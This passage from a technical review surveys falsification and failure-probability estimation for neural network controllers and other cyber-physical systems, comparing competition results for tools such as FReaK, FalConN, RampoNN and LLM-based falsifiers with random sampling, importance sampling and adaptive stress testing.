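|---|---|---|---|---|
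| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 0.084 | 600 | over 60 s |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 0.050 | 600 | over 60 s |
| Random sampling with descent | 50 of 50 | −0.0018 | 87 | 15.8 s |
| Simulated annealing with descent | 50 of 50 | −0.0016 | 62 | 13.1 s |

Each simulation in the combined searches took about twice as long, presumably because of the linearisations, but the searches finished in about a quarter of the time limit.

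Random sampling and annealing were both needed alongside gradient descent. They could find signals that brought the pressure closer to a limit, but could not efficiently adjust a whole signal at once. Gradient descent could, but because it follows the slope from a single starting point, it can end in a local minimum. Sampling and annealing gave it better starting points.

Descent alone may also have stopped so close to zero because the update formula uses the edge of the unsafe region as its target. The error and every change to the input therefore shrink as the run approaches that edge, and crossing it may require an overshoot. Even the successful searches went only slightly past the limit.

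Descent can sometimes find a violation on its own. Yaghoubi and Fainekos also tested a smaller system with two state variables and a five-layer network without memory. Starting from zero disturbance, descent found a violation with a robustness of −0.00000077.

### The condenser in later competitions

The yearly falsification competition added the steam condenser in 2019. *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2019) lists 50 successes in 50 runs for S-TaLiRo, which combined annealing with the same descent method. The average of 62.26 simulations is identical to the one in the original paper, so these may be the same runs and not an independent confirmation.

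By 2025 no entry used this method, and most tools failed to find violations. *ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait, 2025) reports ten trials per tool, each with up to 1,500 simulations. When the tools could choose the form of the input signal, ARIsTEO, ATheNA, FalCAuN, ForeSee and Ψ-TaLiRo found no violations. ATheNA failed even though its hand-written score favours large swings in steam flow near the end of the run.

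FReaK succeeded in all ten trials, with an average of 45 simulations and a median of 29. Like the descent method, it uses information about how the state moves, which it gets from a surrogate model. A surrogate alone is not enough, since ARIsTEO also learns one but searches it less thoroughly.

The condenser result is consistent with FReaK's earlier results. *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models* (2024), which introduced the tool, reports that FReaK reliably found counterexamples on three benchmarks where no tool in the 2022 competition did so consistently.

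FReaK did not take part in 2026, and none of the tools that tried the condenser found a violation. Khandait and colleagues carried over Ψ-TaLiRo's result from 2025. Random sampling also found no violation in ten trials.

In the competition's other division, the steam flow must consist of 20 constant segments of equal length. No tool found a violation there in either year, but FReaK has no result for it, so it is unknown whether one exists. Part-X estimates with 95 per cent confidence that at most 27 in a million of these signals cause a violation. Even at that rate, 1,500 random simulations would have only a 4 per cent chance of finding one.

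Part-X gives an upper limit of zero for its own choice of free-form signals. FReaK found violations, so this limit does not hold for every permitted signal. Part-X relies on a statistical model of the robustness, which can miss rare violations.

### Learning the equations from a few runs

Yaghoubi and Fainekos's method can approximate the linearisations of a black box numerically, but that takes extra simulations. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) instead learn equations for the whole closed loop and calculate gradients from those. Their tool, FalConN, starts with one run whose input jumps randomly between its lower and upper limits.

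FalConN then trains a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), a network that takes the state and input and returns the state's rate of change. A numerical solver adds up these rates over time to produce a trajectory. Training compares this trajectory with the real one and carries the difference backward in time, much as the co-state method does, but it changes the network's weights instead of the input. If engineers know some of the physics, they can write in those equations and train the network to model the rest.

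The next step, symbolic regression, searches for a short formula that gives nearly the same rates of change as the network. Small errors in these rates can build up over a run, so FalConN chooses the formula that produces the most accurate trajectories. In one case, the formula that matched the rates best had a complexity score of 30, but one with a score of 23 gave more accurate trajectories.

A solver then looks for the input with the lowest robustness. It treats the state and input at every time step as unknowns, and the formula links each step to the next. Because the solver needs gradients, FalConN replaces min and max with smooth versions, such as

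min(a, b) ≈ −(1/k) × ln(e^(−ka) + e^(−kb))

With k = 2, the value that FalConN uses, the smoothed minimum of 1 and 1 is 0.65. Both numbers influence the result, so the solver can improve either of them. However, the smoothed value is lower than the true minimum of 1, and this error can make a safe run look like a violation. A larger k reduces the error but makes the folds sharper again.

FalConN therefore runs the proposed input on the original system. If this run satisfies the specification, FalConN adds it to the training data and repeats the cycle. In one successful case, the solver predicted a robustness of −2.13 and the real run gave −2.01.

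Kötz and colleagues tested FalConN on the neural network controller that moves a levitating magnet. Two of the specifications require the magnet to settle near its reference position within a time limit, and a third describes its movement in the first three seconds. The table shows how many of ten trials succeeded and the average number of runs on the original system. The figures for FReaK come from the 2024 competition.

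| Specification | FalConN | FReaK, free-form signals | FReaK, fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling, normal tolerance | 10 of 10, 3.0 runs | 10 of 10, 2.0 runs | 10 of 10, 37.2 runs |
| Settling, wider tolerance | 10 of 10, 2.4 runs | 10 of 10, 30.9 runs | 10 of 10, 534 runs |
| First three seconds | 6 of 10, 4.8 runs | 10 of 10, 192.3 runs | 10 of 10, 165.3 runs |

FalConN could use at most 10 runs per trial, while FReaK could use 1,500. This helps explain FalConN's lower success rate on the third specification. Kötz and colleagues also did not count violations from solver runs that had not converged.

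But FalConN had an easier task on the settling specifications. Under the competition's rules, jumps in the reference position must be at least three seconds apart, even in the free-form division. FalConN could change the reference every 0.2 seconds, and its counterexamples change it rapidly, so the magnet never has time to settle. The comparison also leaves out the computing time for training the network, finding a formula and solving for the input. FalConN is most useful when each run of the original system is slow or expensive.

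### Ruling out groups of runs before the search

A gradient describes the effect of small changes to one run, whereas a reachability calculation can bound the robustness of a whole group of runs. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses such bounds to choose where to run a robustness search. It tests control programs with several branches, such as one formula for the throttle at high speed and another at low speed. A program with four branches, run for ten steps, could follow about a million sequences of branches.

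RampoNN first calculates the range of commands that each branch can produce. It then extends the sequences one step at a time and bounds the robustness of all the runs that begin with a given sequence. It computes these bounds with two networks, one trained to model the physical system's motion and one whose weights encode the robustness rules. If the lower bound is above zero, every run that begins with that sequence is safe. When this happens after the first step, RampoNN can discard about 260,000 of the million sequences. It passes the sequences it cannot prove safe to S-TaLiRo, which searches them for a real violation.

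The bounds must be tight, or RampoNN can discard almost nothing. Its networks therefore replace ReLUs with Bernstein polynomials, which are written so that their smallest and largest coefficients bound the output. For example, a polynomial with Bernstein coefficients 1, 3 and 2 on the interval from 0 to 1 must stay between 1 and 3, and its actual range is 1 to 2.33.

Tsujio and colleagues compared the calculated bounds with the box around 10 million randomly sampled outputs. For an engine model with five layers of 2,048 neurons, the bounds had about 18,700 times the volume of the sampled box for the ReLU network and about 20 times for the Bernstein network. The paper's text puts the Bernstein figure at 19 per cent above the sampled volume, but its table gives 1,900 per cent. Random samples tend to miss extreme outputs, so the true output sets may be larger than the sampled boxes, and the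 bounds somewhat tighter than these ratios suggest.

In tests on a water tank and a car engine, RampoNN cut the time needed to find violations by up to 98 per cent. With ten steps and a three-hour limit, only RampoNN found the engine violations that appear late in a sequence. S-TaLiRo without guidance ran out of time. A version of RampoNN that used ReLU networks could discard almost nothing and also ran out of time.

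Tsujio and colleagues also used RampoNN to repair an engine controller. The original program had no branches, and RampoNN found a violation in 40 seconds. They then added a safety mode for speeds above 80, and RampoNN found another violation in about a minute, in the switch to that mode. After another repair, RampoNN ran for 17 minutes without finding a violation, though S-TaLiRo may have missed one in the last uncertain sequences.

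The controllers in these tests were ordinary programs, and the neural networks modelled only the physical system and the specification. A ReLU controller could also count as a branching program, with one branch for each linear piece, but it may have far too many pieces for this approach. The tests therefore do not show how well RampoNN would work on a neural network controller.

### Misleading gradients and false counterexamples

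A gradient can be wrong or missing where the system changes abruptly. If a car is close to shifting gear, a linearisation in the current gear leaves out what happens after the shift. Yaghoubi and Fainekos limit their method to networks with smooth units, although they suggest ways to extend it to ReLUs. Kötz and colleagues chose the levitating magnet partly because it does not switch between modes in this way, and they leave systems that do to future work.

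Gradients can also become too small to use. In the closed loop that halves its state at each step, a disturbance 20 steps before the critical time has about a millionth of the effect of one at the last step. That tiny gradient is accurate, because the early disturbance hardly matters. A tiny gradient is misleading when it comes from a smooth unit near the end of its range. The slope of tanh at an input of 5 is about 0.0002, so small changes to that input do almost nothing, but a large one could switch the output from one extreme to the other. In an unstable system, gradients can instead grow very large and be accurate only for tiny optimisation steps.

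A learned model can produce false counterexamples and miss real violations. Replaying each counterexample on the original system exposes the false ones, but missed violations are harder to notice. RampoNN allows for model error by widening its bounds at every step, but the tester has to supply a limit on that error. If the real error is larger, RampoNN may discard a sequence that contains a violation, and no later run would reveal the mistake.

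Yaghoubi and Fainekos's method simulates the original system throughout, but the violations it finds can be so small that they might come from rounding or the simulator's time step. A tester who finds a robustness of −0.00000077 should repeat the run with a finer time step, or continue the search until the violation is too large for these errors to explain.

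## Search methods compared with random sampling

The yearly falsification competition includes uniform random sampling as a baseline, so its results show how much better guided search performs. In 2026, Khandait and colleagues had each team run its tool ten times on each specification, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. The teams used their own computers and submitted the inputs they found that violated a specification, and the organisers checked most of these with separate software.

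The free-form division has 21 specifications for systems with input signals. Random sampling found a violation in all ten runs for 12 of them, in some runs for four, and in none for the other five. The table compares random sampling with ForeSee, which searches for the best part of the specification to measure, and ConBO-LS, which uses Bayesian optimisation. It also includes LLM-Falsifier, which uses a language model to generate inputs. LLM-Falsifier was not in the competition, but Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested it on the same specifications with a limit of 100 simulations per run. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets.

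| Specification | Random sampling | ForeSee | ConBO-LS | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox car: speed limit of 120 for 20 s | 0 | 8 (472.6) | 0 | 10 (1.0) |
| Gearbox car: engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 (7.6) | 7 (52.4) | 10 (9.7) | 10 (1.0) |
| Gearbox car: first-gear rule | 1 (923) | 10 (34.0) | 0 | 0 |
| Magnet: settling, normal tolerance | 10 (38.6) | 10 (72.9) | 10 (366.9) | 1 (97.0) |
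| Magnet: settling, wider tolerance | 0 | 9 (326.1) | 0 | 0 |
| Magnet: first three seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (1.0) |
| Five cars: gap reaches 15 in every 30 s | 10 (15.4) | 0 | 10 (20.2) | 10 (1.0) |
| Five cars: gap holds at 8 for 5 s in every 30 s | 0 | 8 (522.8) | 0 | 5 (58.6) |

### Where random sampling won and lost

On the speed rule, which the competition calls AT1, random sampling found no violations in 15,000 simulations, while ForeSee succeeded in eight runs out of ten. ConBO-LS, ARIsTEO and ATheNA also found none. ATheNA failed even though its hand-written score rewards high throttle and light braking, and full throttle with no braking, which an engineer would probably try first, violates the rule.

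About one random input in eight violates the engine-speed rule, AT2, so a search can save only a few simulations. ForeSee needed more simulations than random sampling and failed in three runs.

The magnet is the only system in the table with a neural network controller. With the normal tolerance, random sampling needed 38.6 simulations on average, about half as many as ForeSee and a tenth as many as ConBO-LS. Ten runs per tool are too few to be sure that random sampling needs fewer simulations than ForeSee, since the medians were 27 and 32. ConBO-LS had a median of 236, and that difference is too large to be due to chance.

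The organisers also tested a wider tolerance, raising a constant called β from 0.03 to 0.04. At a reference position of 2, this allows the magnet to be 0.085 away instead of 0.065. With this small change, random sampling found no violations in 15,000 simulations, while ForeSee succeeded in nine runs. A tester who had used random sampling successfully at the original tolerance would have had no warning of this failure.

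ForeSee's result on the five cars is harder to explain. It found no violation of the rule that the gap must reach 15, although about one random input in 15 violates it. Even a poorly guided search should have found a violation in 15,000 simulations, so the search may have started from the same safe region each time, or it may have been set up wrongly.

When the methods are ranked by number of successful runs, with ties broken by average number of simulations, random sampling did better than ConBO-LS on 12 of the 21 specifications and worse on 4. It did better than ForeSee on 10 and worse on 9. In each comparison, both methods failed on the remaining specifications.

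The comparison with ConBO-LS is not quite fair, because it is allowed 1,500 simulations for all of a system's specifications together, whereas the other tools are allowed 1,500 for each. It also starts with 100 sampled inputs, so on easy specifications it is mostly doing random sampling. However, random sampling could also reuse its simulations, because its inputs do not depend on the specification. For example, a tester can check every random run of the gearbox car against all ten of the car's specifications.

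FReaK, the strongest optimiser of 2025, is missing from the 2026 results. It searches a learned surrogate model, and in the 2025 competition it succeeded in all ten runs on 20 of the 21 specifications that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used for their comparison. It beat random sampling on all 20, needing 4.8 simulations for the speed rule and 8.7 for the first-gear rule. On the remaining specification, a rule for the five cars, the best competitor needed 31.4 simulations and random sampling needed 28.5.

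Khandait and colleagues declared no winner in 2026 because no tool was best overall. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) reports a similar pattern in systems with AI controllers. Each of the four falsification methods in the study failed on at least one system where another method found a violation. A tester who has time for only one method therefore risks missing a violation that another would find.

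### What the simulation counts leave out

The averages cover successful runs only, which can make an unreliable tool look fast. On the magnet with the normal tolerance, ARIsTEO averaged 25.0 simulations against random sampling's 38.6, but it succeeded in only three of ten runs. If each failed run is counted as using its full budget of 1,500 simulations, ARIsTEO needed about 3,500 simulations for each violation it found. The same calculation raises ForeSee's average from 473 to about 850 for the speed rule, and from 326 to about 490 for the wider tolerance.

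CRLFal and FlexiFal took part only in the fixed-format division, where signals must consist of constant segments, and the free-form table repeats their results from that division. These include CRLFal's ten successes on the speed rule, with an average of 30.7 simulations. Random sampling found no violation of that rule in either format, so the difference in format does not explain CRLFal's advantage.

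On other rules, the format matters more than the search method. For the first-gear rule, random sampling found one violation in about 14,400 free-form simulations, but needed an average of only 20.5 simulations per violation in the fixed format. For the same rule applied to second gear, the fixed format raised the average from 4.1 to 74.1. ForeSee used constant segments in both divisions, and its results for the gearbox car are identical in the two tables. Random sampling did better than ForeSee on five of the ten gearbox rules in the free-form division, but on only three in the fixed format, where both methods searched the same kind of signal.

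The counts also exclude the work of preparing a tool. ATheNA's developers studied each model to write a separate score for each specification. FlexiFal's team chose the size of the initial data set by trial and error, aiming for the smallest that still led to a violation, and FlexiFal's results do not include the simulations from those trials. Random sampling needs no such tuning, although someone still has to choose the range and format of the inputs.

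The main results also exclude computing time, because the teams used different machines. ARIsTEO's count leaves out the runs of its surrogate model, and GLLMPro's leaves out inputs that its filter rejected before simulation. Training a policy, fitting a statistical model or waiting for a language model can take longer than the simulations it saves.

A few results contradict each other. For one rule about an engine's fuel mixture, random sampling found no violation in ten fixed-format runs, but Part-X estimated that more than half of all permitted inputs violate the rule. If both had tested the same inputs in the same way, random sampling would have found a violation almost immediately. The organisers' software confirmed none of the violations Part-X reported for this rule. It also rejected some of ARIsTEO's because the result files had rounded throttle values just below the 61.2 limit up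 to 61.2.

### What language models added

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared LLM-Falsifier with the 2025 competitors on 21 specifications. It ranked first on 14, including two ties. On six of them, it found a violation with its first simulation in every run. A numerical optimiser could do this only by luck or with a well-chosen starting point.

It also failed completely on four specifications: two gear rules, the magnet's wider tolerance and the steam condenser. On the magnet with the normal tolerance, it succeeded once in ten runs. The limit of 100 simulations does not explain this result. Random sampling needed an average of 38.6 simulations to find a violation, so 100 random inputs would include at least one about 93 per cent of the time.

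GLLMPro, which uses GPT-5, had similarly mixed results in the fixed-format division:

| Specification | Random sampling | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|
| Gearbox car: speed limit | 0 | 10 (1) |
| Gearbox car: fourth-gear rule | 10 (47.9) | 10 (161) |
| Pacemaker: 8 to 15 beats in 10 s | 6 (575.8) | 10 (4.8) |
| Five cars: rule linking two gaps | 10 (37.4) | 7 (250.9) |

The language models did best when an extreme input caused the violation and the signal names suggested which extreme to try. On problems that involved reasoning about gears or the gaps between several cars, they could do worse than random sampling.

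### Familiar names and published benchmarks

The names of the signals explain part of this success. Adding the names and the specification to a prompt with numbered inputs cut a small model's average number of simulations on the speed rule from 25 to 1.4. But Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues added both at once, so the experiment does not show how much the names alone contributed.

On other specifications, the model did well without either. It found a violation of the rule for the magnet's first three seconds on its first attempt in every run, although random sampling had found none in 15,000 simulations. It needed only 1.5 simulations for the engine-speed rule. The numbered prompt still gave the range of each input, so the model may have started with a simple signal, such as one held at a limit. An ordinary optimiser could do the same by testing a few extreme and constant signals before searching.

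Giving a model named inputs and the specification can also make it perform worse. With numbered inputs, the small model succeeded in all ten runs on the rule linking two gaps between the five cars, using 12 simulations on average. With the names and the specification, it succeeded in only five runs and needed an average of 59 simulations.

Names can strongly affect how language models perform on other tasks. *ALIAS* (2026), which tests how well models write formal specifications of software and how much they rely on memory, cites a result in which supplying the expected names raised correctness up to 11-fold. Part of that gain may be due to format, since a checker can reject a specification just for using different names. *ALIAS* also cites research in which removing names lowered models' scores even on questions about what a program does when it runs, which the names do not affect.

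The models may also have seen the benchmarks during training. If they had simply memorised the answers, LLM-Falsifier should have been able to violate the first-gear rule, which belongs to the same benchmark, but it never did. Training could still have helped without memorisation, for instance if the data included the fact that full throttle breaks the speed rule.

Testers could separate these explanations by changing the signal names but keeping the system and the specification. If a model does as well with "signal A" as with "throttle", the names matter little. Swapping the names of the throttle and the brake would show whether a model corrects its assumptions after a few simulations. To test for memorisation, testers would need a new system, or an old one with changed limits and dynamics, so that published answers no longer work.

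### When cheap random tests are more efficient

Software engineers have long asked whether random testing can compete with more careful methods. In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, Böhme and Paul describe early experiments in which dividing a program's inputs into groups and testing each group found only slightly more errors than random testing.

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, explain how the time each test takes affects this comparison. They divide the inputs into groups in which either every input reveals the same error or none does. Random testing takes one unit of time per test and may sample the same group repeatedly. Their ideal systematic method never repeats a group, but it takes c units per test because it has to analyse the program first.

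If the groups are equal in size, then after n units of time the two methods have on average covered these shares of the input space:

random: 1 − (1 − 1/k)^n

systematic: n/(c × k)

With 100 groups and c = 2, random testing covers 55 per cent of the groups after 80 units of time, while the systematic method covers 40 per cent. Both reach 80 per cent after 160 units. From then on the systematic method is ahead, because most random tests land in groups already covered.

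To cover a share x of the inputs sooner than random testing, the systematic method must keep c below about −ln(1 − x)/x. This is 2.6 for 90 per cent coverage and 4.65 for 99 per cent. For groups of any size, Böhme and Paul prove a looser limit of

1/(e × x × (1 − x))

where e is about 2.718. For 90 per cent coverage, the limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41. At 99 per cent, the formula gives 37, but in their simulations the systematic method already lost its advantage at a c of 7 or less. Real methods sometimes repeat groups, so they can afford even less analysis.

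The result changes when the aim is to find as many errors as possible and most of them affect very few inputs. In a simulation with a few huge groups of inputs and many tiny ones, random testing found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests. In that simulation, a systematic test could take up to 100 times as long as a random one and still be worthwhile.

Böhme and Paul exclude searches that stop at the first failing input, which is what most falsification tools do, so their limits do not apply directly. But the same reasoning gives a simple rule. Suppose a random test costs one unit, and a guided test costs c units, including the time needed to choose the input. If a random input causes a violation with probability p, random sampling costs 1/p units per violation on average. A search that needs m simulations per violation costs c × m. The search is therefore cheaper when

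c < 1/(p × m)

The next table applies this to the free-form results, treating each failed run as having used the full budget. Where random sampling found nothing in 15,000 simulations, the table gives the lowest average number of simulations per find that is compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence.

| Specification and tool | Simulations per violation, random | Simulations per violation, search | Search is cheaper if c is below |
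|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit, ForeSee | over 5,000 | 850 | at least 5.9 |
| Engine speed, Part-X | 7.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Magnet, normal tolerance, ForeSee | 38.6 | 72.9 | 0.5 |
| Magnet, normal tolerance, Part-X | 38.6 | 15.2 | 2.5 |
| Magnet, wider tolerance, ForeSee | over 5,000 | 490 | at least 10 |

ForeSee cannot beat random sampling on the magnet's normal tolerance, because c is never less than 1. The competition's results give the share of Part-X's running time spent on simulation, and c is 1 divided by that share. On the engine-speed rule, the share was 53 per cent, so c was about 1.9, and Part-X probably took longer than random sampling even though it used fewer simulations. On the magnet, the share was 84 per cent, so c was only 1.2 and the search was worth its extra time.

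The effect is larger for language models. On one rule that combines engine speed and car speed, LLM-Falsifier needed 4.7 simulations on average, against 251 for random sampling. If LLM-Falsifier takes about 82 seconds to choose each input, as mentioned earlier, random sampling is faster on this rule when a simulation takes less than about 1.6 seconds. On the engine-speed rule, it is faster for simulations of up to about 12 seconds. On the speed rule, random sampling may never find a violation, so even very fast simulations would hardly help.

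### Choosing a method

Random sampling is the better choice when violations are common or tests are very quick. If more than about one input in a hundred causes a violation, 300 random tests will find one 95 per cent of the time, so a search would save few tests. Evaluating a small network on its own takes so little time that random sampling may find even a violation that affects one input in 100,000.

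Access to many computers also favours random sampling, because all the tests can run at once. A search that needs each result before choosing the next input cannot use a hundred machines as easily. Random sampling is also sensible when the robustness values do not show which inputs to try next, or when the tester wants to check many specifications with the same simulations. Even if it finds no violations, it puts an upper limit on how common they are.

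A guided search is worth the extra computation when violations are rare, each simulation is slow and the robustness falls steadily as the input approaches a violation. The speed rule and the magnet's wider tolerance are rare cases of this kind, but ConBO-LS failed on both, so a particular search can fail even on a suitable problem. FReaK's results suggest that searching a surrogate model can be far more efficient than random sampling if the tester can build an accurate one from a few runs. A language model is most useful when simulations take minutes or hours and the signals have meaningful names.

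Most testers do not know in advance what fraction of inputs cause a violation (p), so it makes sense to combine the methods. Böhme and Paul suggest starting with random tests and switching when the next discovery is likely to take longer by random testing than by the systematic method. A tester looking for a single violation can start with a few extreme and constant signals, then run about as many random simulations as a guided search would probably need. If the search would need 850 simulations, 850 random ones have a 95 per cent chance of exposing any fault that affects more than about one input in 280. If these expose no violation, the tester can use them as initial data for the search. The total number of simulations is then at most about double what the search alone would have needed.

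## Estimating how probable a failure is

A counterexample shows that a controller can fail, but not how often. Plain random sampling, often called Monte Carlo sampling, can estimate the probability of failure directly. If the tester draws N runs from the conditions of real use and k of them fail, the estimate is k/N. Rare failures again require many runs. If the true probability is p, the typical error of the estimate, as a share of p, is about 1/√(Np). Reducing the error to 10 per cent therefore takes about 100 failures, or 10 million runs if the controller fails once in 100,000.

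A guided search finds failures much faster, but the share of its tests that fail is not an estimate of the failure probability. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, tested a neural network that detects runways in images from an aircraft's camera. Their search chose 999 simulated approaches, and the network missed the runway in 571 of them, or 57 per cent. They estimate that it would miss the runway in 0.58 per cent of real approaches. The share in the tests was higher because the search picked conditions in which the network was likely to fail. A different search would have produced a different share for the same network.

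### Weighting each failure

Importance sampling corrects for this if the tester knows how likely the method was to pick each input. The tester draws inputs from a distribution q, called the proposal, which favours the dangerous region. Each failure then counts by its weight, p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability density of input x in real use and q(x) is its density under the proposal:

estimated failure probability = (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failures

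In the invented throttle controller, all inputs are equally likely, and the violations fill a triangle that covers 1/240 of the input space. Suppose the tester draws inputs only from a box around that triangle, with s from 9 to 10 and h from 7 to 8. The box covers 1/80 of the input space, so the proposal picks each input in it 80 times as often as uniform sampling would. Every failure therefore has a weight of 1/80. A third of the box violates the limit, so 300 samples should give about 100 failures, and the estimate is

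(100 × 1/80) / 300 = 1/240

which is correct. The number of failures typically varies by about 8, so the estimate is typically off by about 8 per cent. Uniform sampling would need about 36,000 inputs to be as accurate. With only 300, it would have a 29 per cent chance of finding no failure at all.

The best proposal draws only failures, each in proportion to p(x). Every weight then equals the failure probability, so a single sample would give the exact answer. But the tester would already have to know the failure probability to build this proposal, so practical methods try to approximate this proposal.

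### Missing a failure mode

Importance sampling is correct on average only if the proposal can generate every failing input that occurs in real use. Suppose the throttle controller also exceeds the limit whenever s is below 0.5 and h is below 2. This affects 1/80 of all inputs and raises the failure probability to 1/60. The box around the triangle contains none of these inputs, so the estimate is still about 1/240, four times too low. Repeating the test would give nearly the same number each time, which could make the estimate look reliable.

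One safeguard is to draw half of the inputs from the box and half from the whole input space. Out of 600 inputs, about 101 would then be failures in the triangle, with a weight of 2/81 each, and three or four would be failures from the second fault, with a weight of 2 each. The estimate is correct on average, but it depends heavily on the few failures from the second fault. With three of them it is about 1/71, and with five it is 1/48. There is also a 2 per cent chance that the sample contains none.

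Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, measured this kind of error on a simulated pendulum that a controller balances upright. The pendulum can fall left or right, but an older technique, the cross-entropy method, learned a proposal that pushed the pendulum in only one direction. Its estimates were 54 per cent too low on average and varied little over ten trials.

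The weights are harder to control in long runs, because a run's weight is the product of the weights at each step. Suppose each of 50 disturbances is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the proposal picks +1 nine times out of ten. Each +1 has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each −1 has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. A failure with five −1s therefore counts 9^5, or 59,049, times as much as one with none. A few rare runs can then determine the whole estimate. Delecki and colleagues note that the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions, though a good proposal can reduce it.

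### The most likely failure

Some methods look for the most likely failure instead of estimating the total probability of failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that in many settings a tester can almost always cause a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any controller to avoid it. A failure that is likely in real use is more helpful to engineers.

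Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to choose the disturbance at each step. The reward for a run has three parts:

- at every step, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability density
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty if the run ends safely, equal to the distance by which it missed a failure

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the run with the highest reward is the most likely failure. The penalty guides the search before it has found any failure. In their survey, Corso and colleagues describe a related objective that may be easier to optimise: a run's safety score minus a multiple of its probability.

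Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid other aircraft. The researchers had only the compiled software and could not see its internal state, so they searched over the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, which determined how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search could return to a promising moment and try other continuations.

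The search covered 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each. In 18 encounters, it found a run in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With three aircraft, it found such runs in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and then the same instruction to climb, so they stayed at similar heights as they converged. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

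Lee and colleagues also searched for runs in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and for the reverse. Each search returned 27,000 runs, with 28 failures for ACAS X alone and 39 for TCAS alone. Studies that used plain Monte Carlo sampling had also found TCAS to be less safe. But Lee and colleagues' counts come from an optimiser, so they do not show how much more often TCAS fails. The 28 failures also came from only 10 starting situations, so the difference between 28 and 39 could easily be due to chance.

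The probability of the most likely failure can be far below the total failure probability. Suppose that at each of 20 steps a nearby car accelerates hard with probability 0.001 and mildly with probability 0.01. A crash occurs if the car accelerates hard at one particular step or mildly at any two steps. The run with one hard acceleration is about ten times as likely as any single run with two mild ones, so adaptive stress testing would return it. But there are 190 ways to choose two steps out of 20, so crashes after two mild accelerations are about 20 times as likely overall as crashes after one hard acceleration.

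The likelihoods that Lee and colleagues report, such as 5.3 × 10^−18 for one encounter, are probability densities, not probabilities. A density depends on the units of measurement, so an error that is uniform between 0 and 10 centimetres has a density of 0.1 per centimetre or 10 per metre. The reported likelihoods can help to rank similar encounters, but they do not show how often an encounter will happen.

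### Proposals that depend on the state

Whether a disturbance is dangerous depends on what the system is doing at the time, so a good proposal should take the current state into account. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, derive the ideal rule for a system in which each disturbance fully determines the next state. If v(s) is the probability that a run now in state s will end in a failure, the proposal should pick disturbance x with probability

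p(x | s) × v(s′) / v(s)

where s′ is the state that x leads to. For example, suppose a gust has a probability of 0.01 and leads to a state with a failure probability of 0.5. Without the gust, the next state has a failure probability of 0.001. Then v(s) = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599, and the proposal should include the gust with probability 0.005/0.00599, or 83 per cent of the time.

To use this rule, the tester needs v(s) for every state. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer calculated it for simulated traffic by working backwards from collisions. Each car had 900 possible states, so there were 810,000 combinations for two cars and about 590 trillion for five. For five cars, they therefore did the calculation separately for each pair that included the car under test, and trained a network to combine the results. In the two-car scenario, plain Monte Carlo sampling found the fewest failures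 of the four methods they compared.

Delecki and colleagues learn the proposal from simulations, so they don't need to calculate v(s). In their method, SPAIS, neural networks take the state as input and return the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution, from which the software draws the next disturbance. The method keeps a set of simulated runs and gradually replaces them with runs that better represent likely failures. It then trains the networks to make the disturbances in those runs more probable. To help this process start, it gives some weight to near misses as well as to failures.

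They compared the methods on four simulated systems, with 50,000 runs per trial. The table shows the average error over ten trials, as a percentage of the true failure probability.

| System | Failure probability | Failures expected in 50,000 random runs | Monte Carlo error | Cross-entropy error | SPAIS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1 in 51,000 | 1.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a crosswalk | 1 in 17,000 | 3.0 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
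| Aircraft collision avoidance | 1 in 45,000 | 1.1 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 1 in 15,000 | 3.3 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

Plain Monte Carlo sampling would need about 9 million runs on the pendulum to reduce its average error to 6 per cent. The "true" probabilities are also estimates, each from 10 million random runs. About 196 of the pendulum runs failed, which leaves an uncertainty of about 7 per cent. The real error of SPAIS could therefore be somewhat smaller or larger than the table shows, but this uncertainty is too small to explain its advantage over Monte Carlo sampling.

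Engineers can also use the learned proposal to see how failures happen. For the F-16, SPAIS learned to increase the error in the measured roll angle just before the controller began to pull up. This delayed the manoeuvre and caused more crashes.

### Bayesian safety validation

Moss and colleagues' method, Bayesian safety validation, estimates which inputs cause failures, then adds up how likely those inputs are in real use. It needs only a pass or fail for each test. A Gaussian process uses the results to predict the probability of failure for every untested input. Each round adds three tests: one where the prediction is uncertain, one near the predicted edge of a failure region, and one inside a predicted failure region. All three are weighted towards inputs that are likely in real use, though for the first two this weighting fades over time.

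After the last round, the software places a grid of 500 × 500 points over the two inputs. The estimate is the total likelihood of the points where the model predicts a failure, divided by the total likelihood of all the points.

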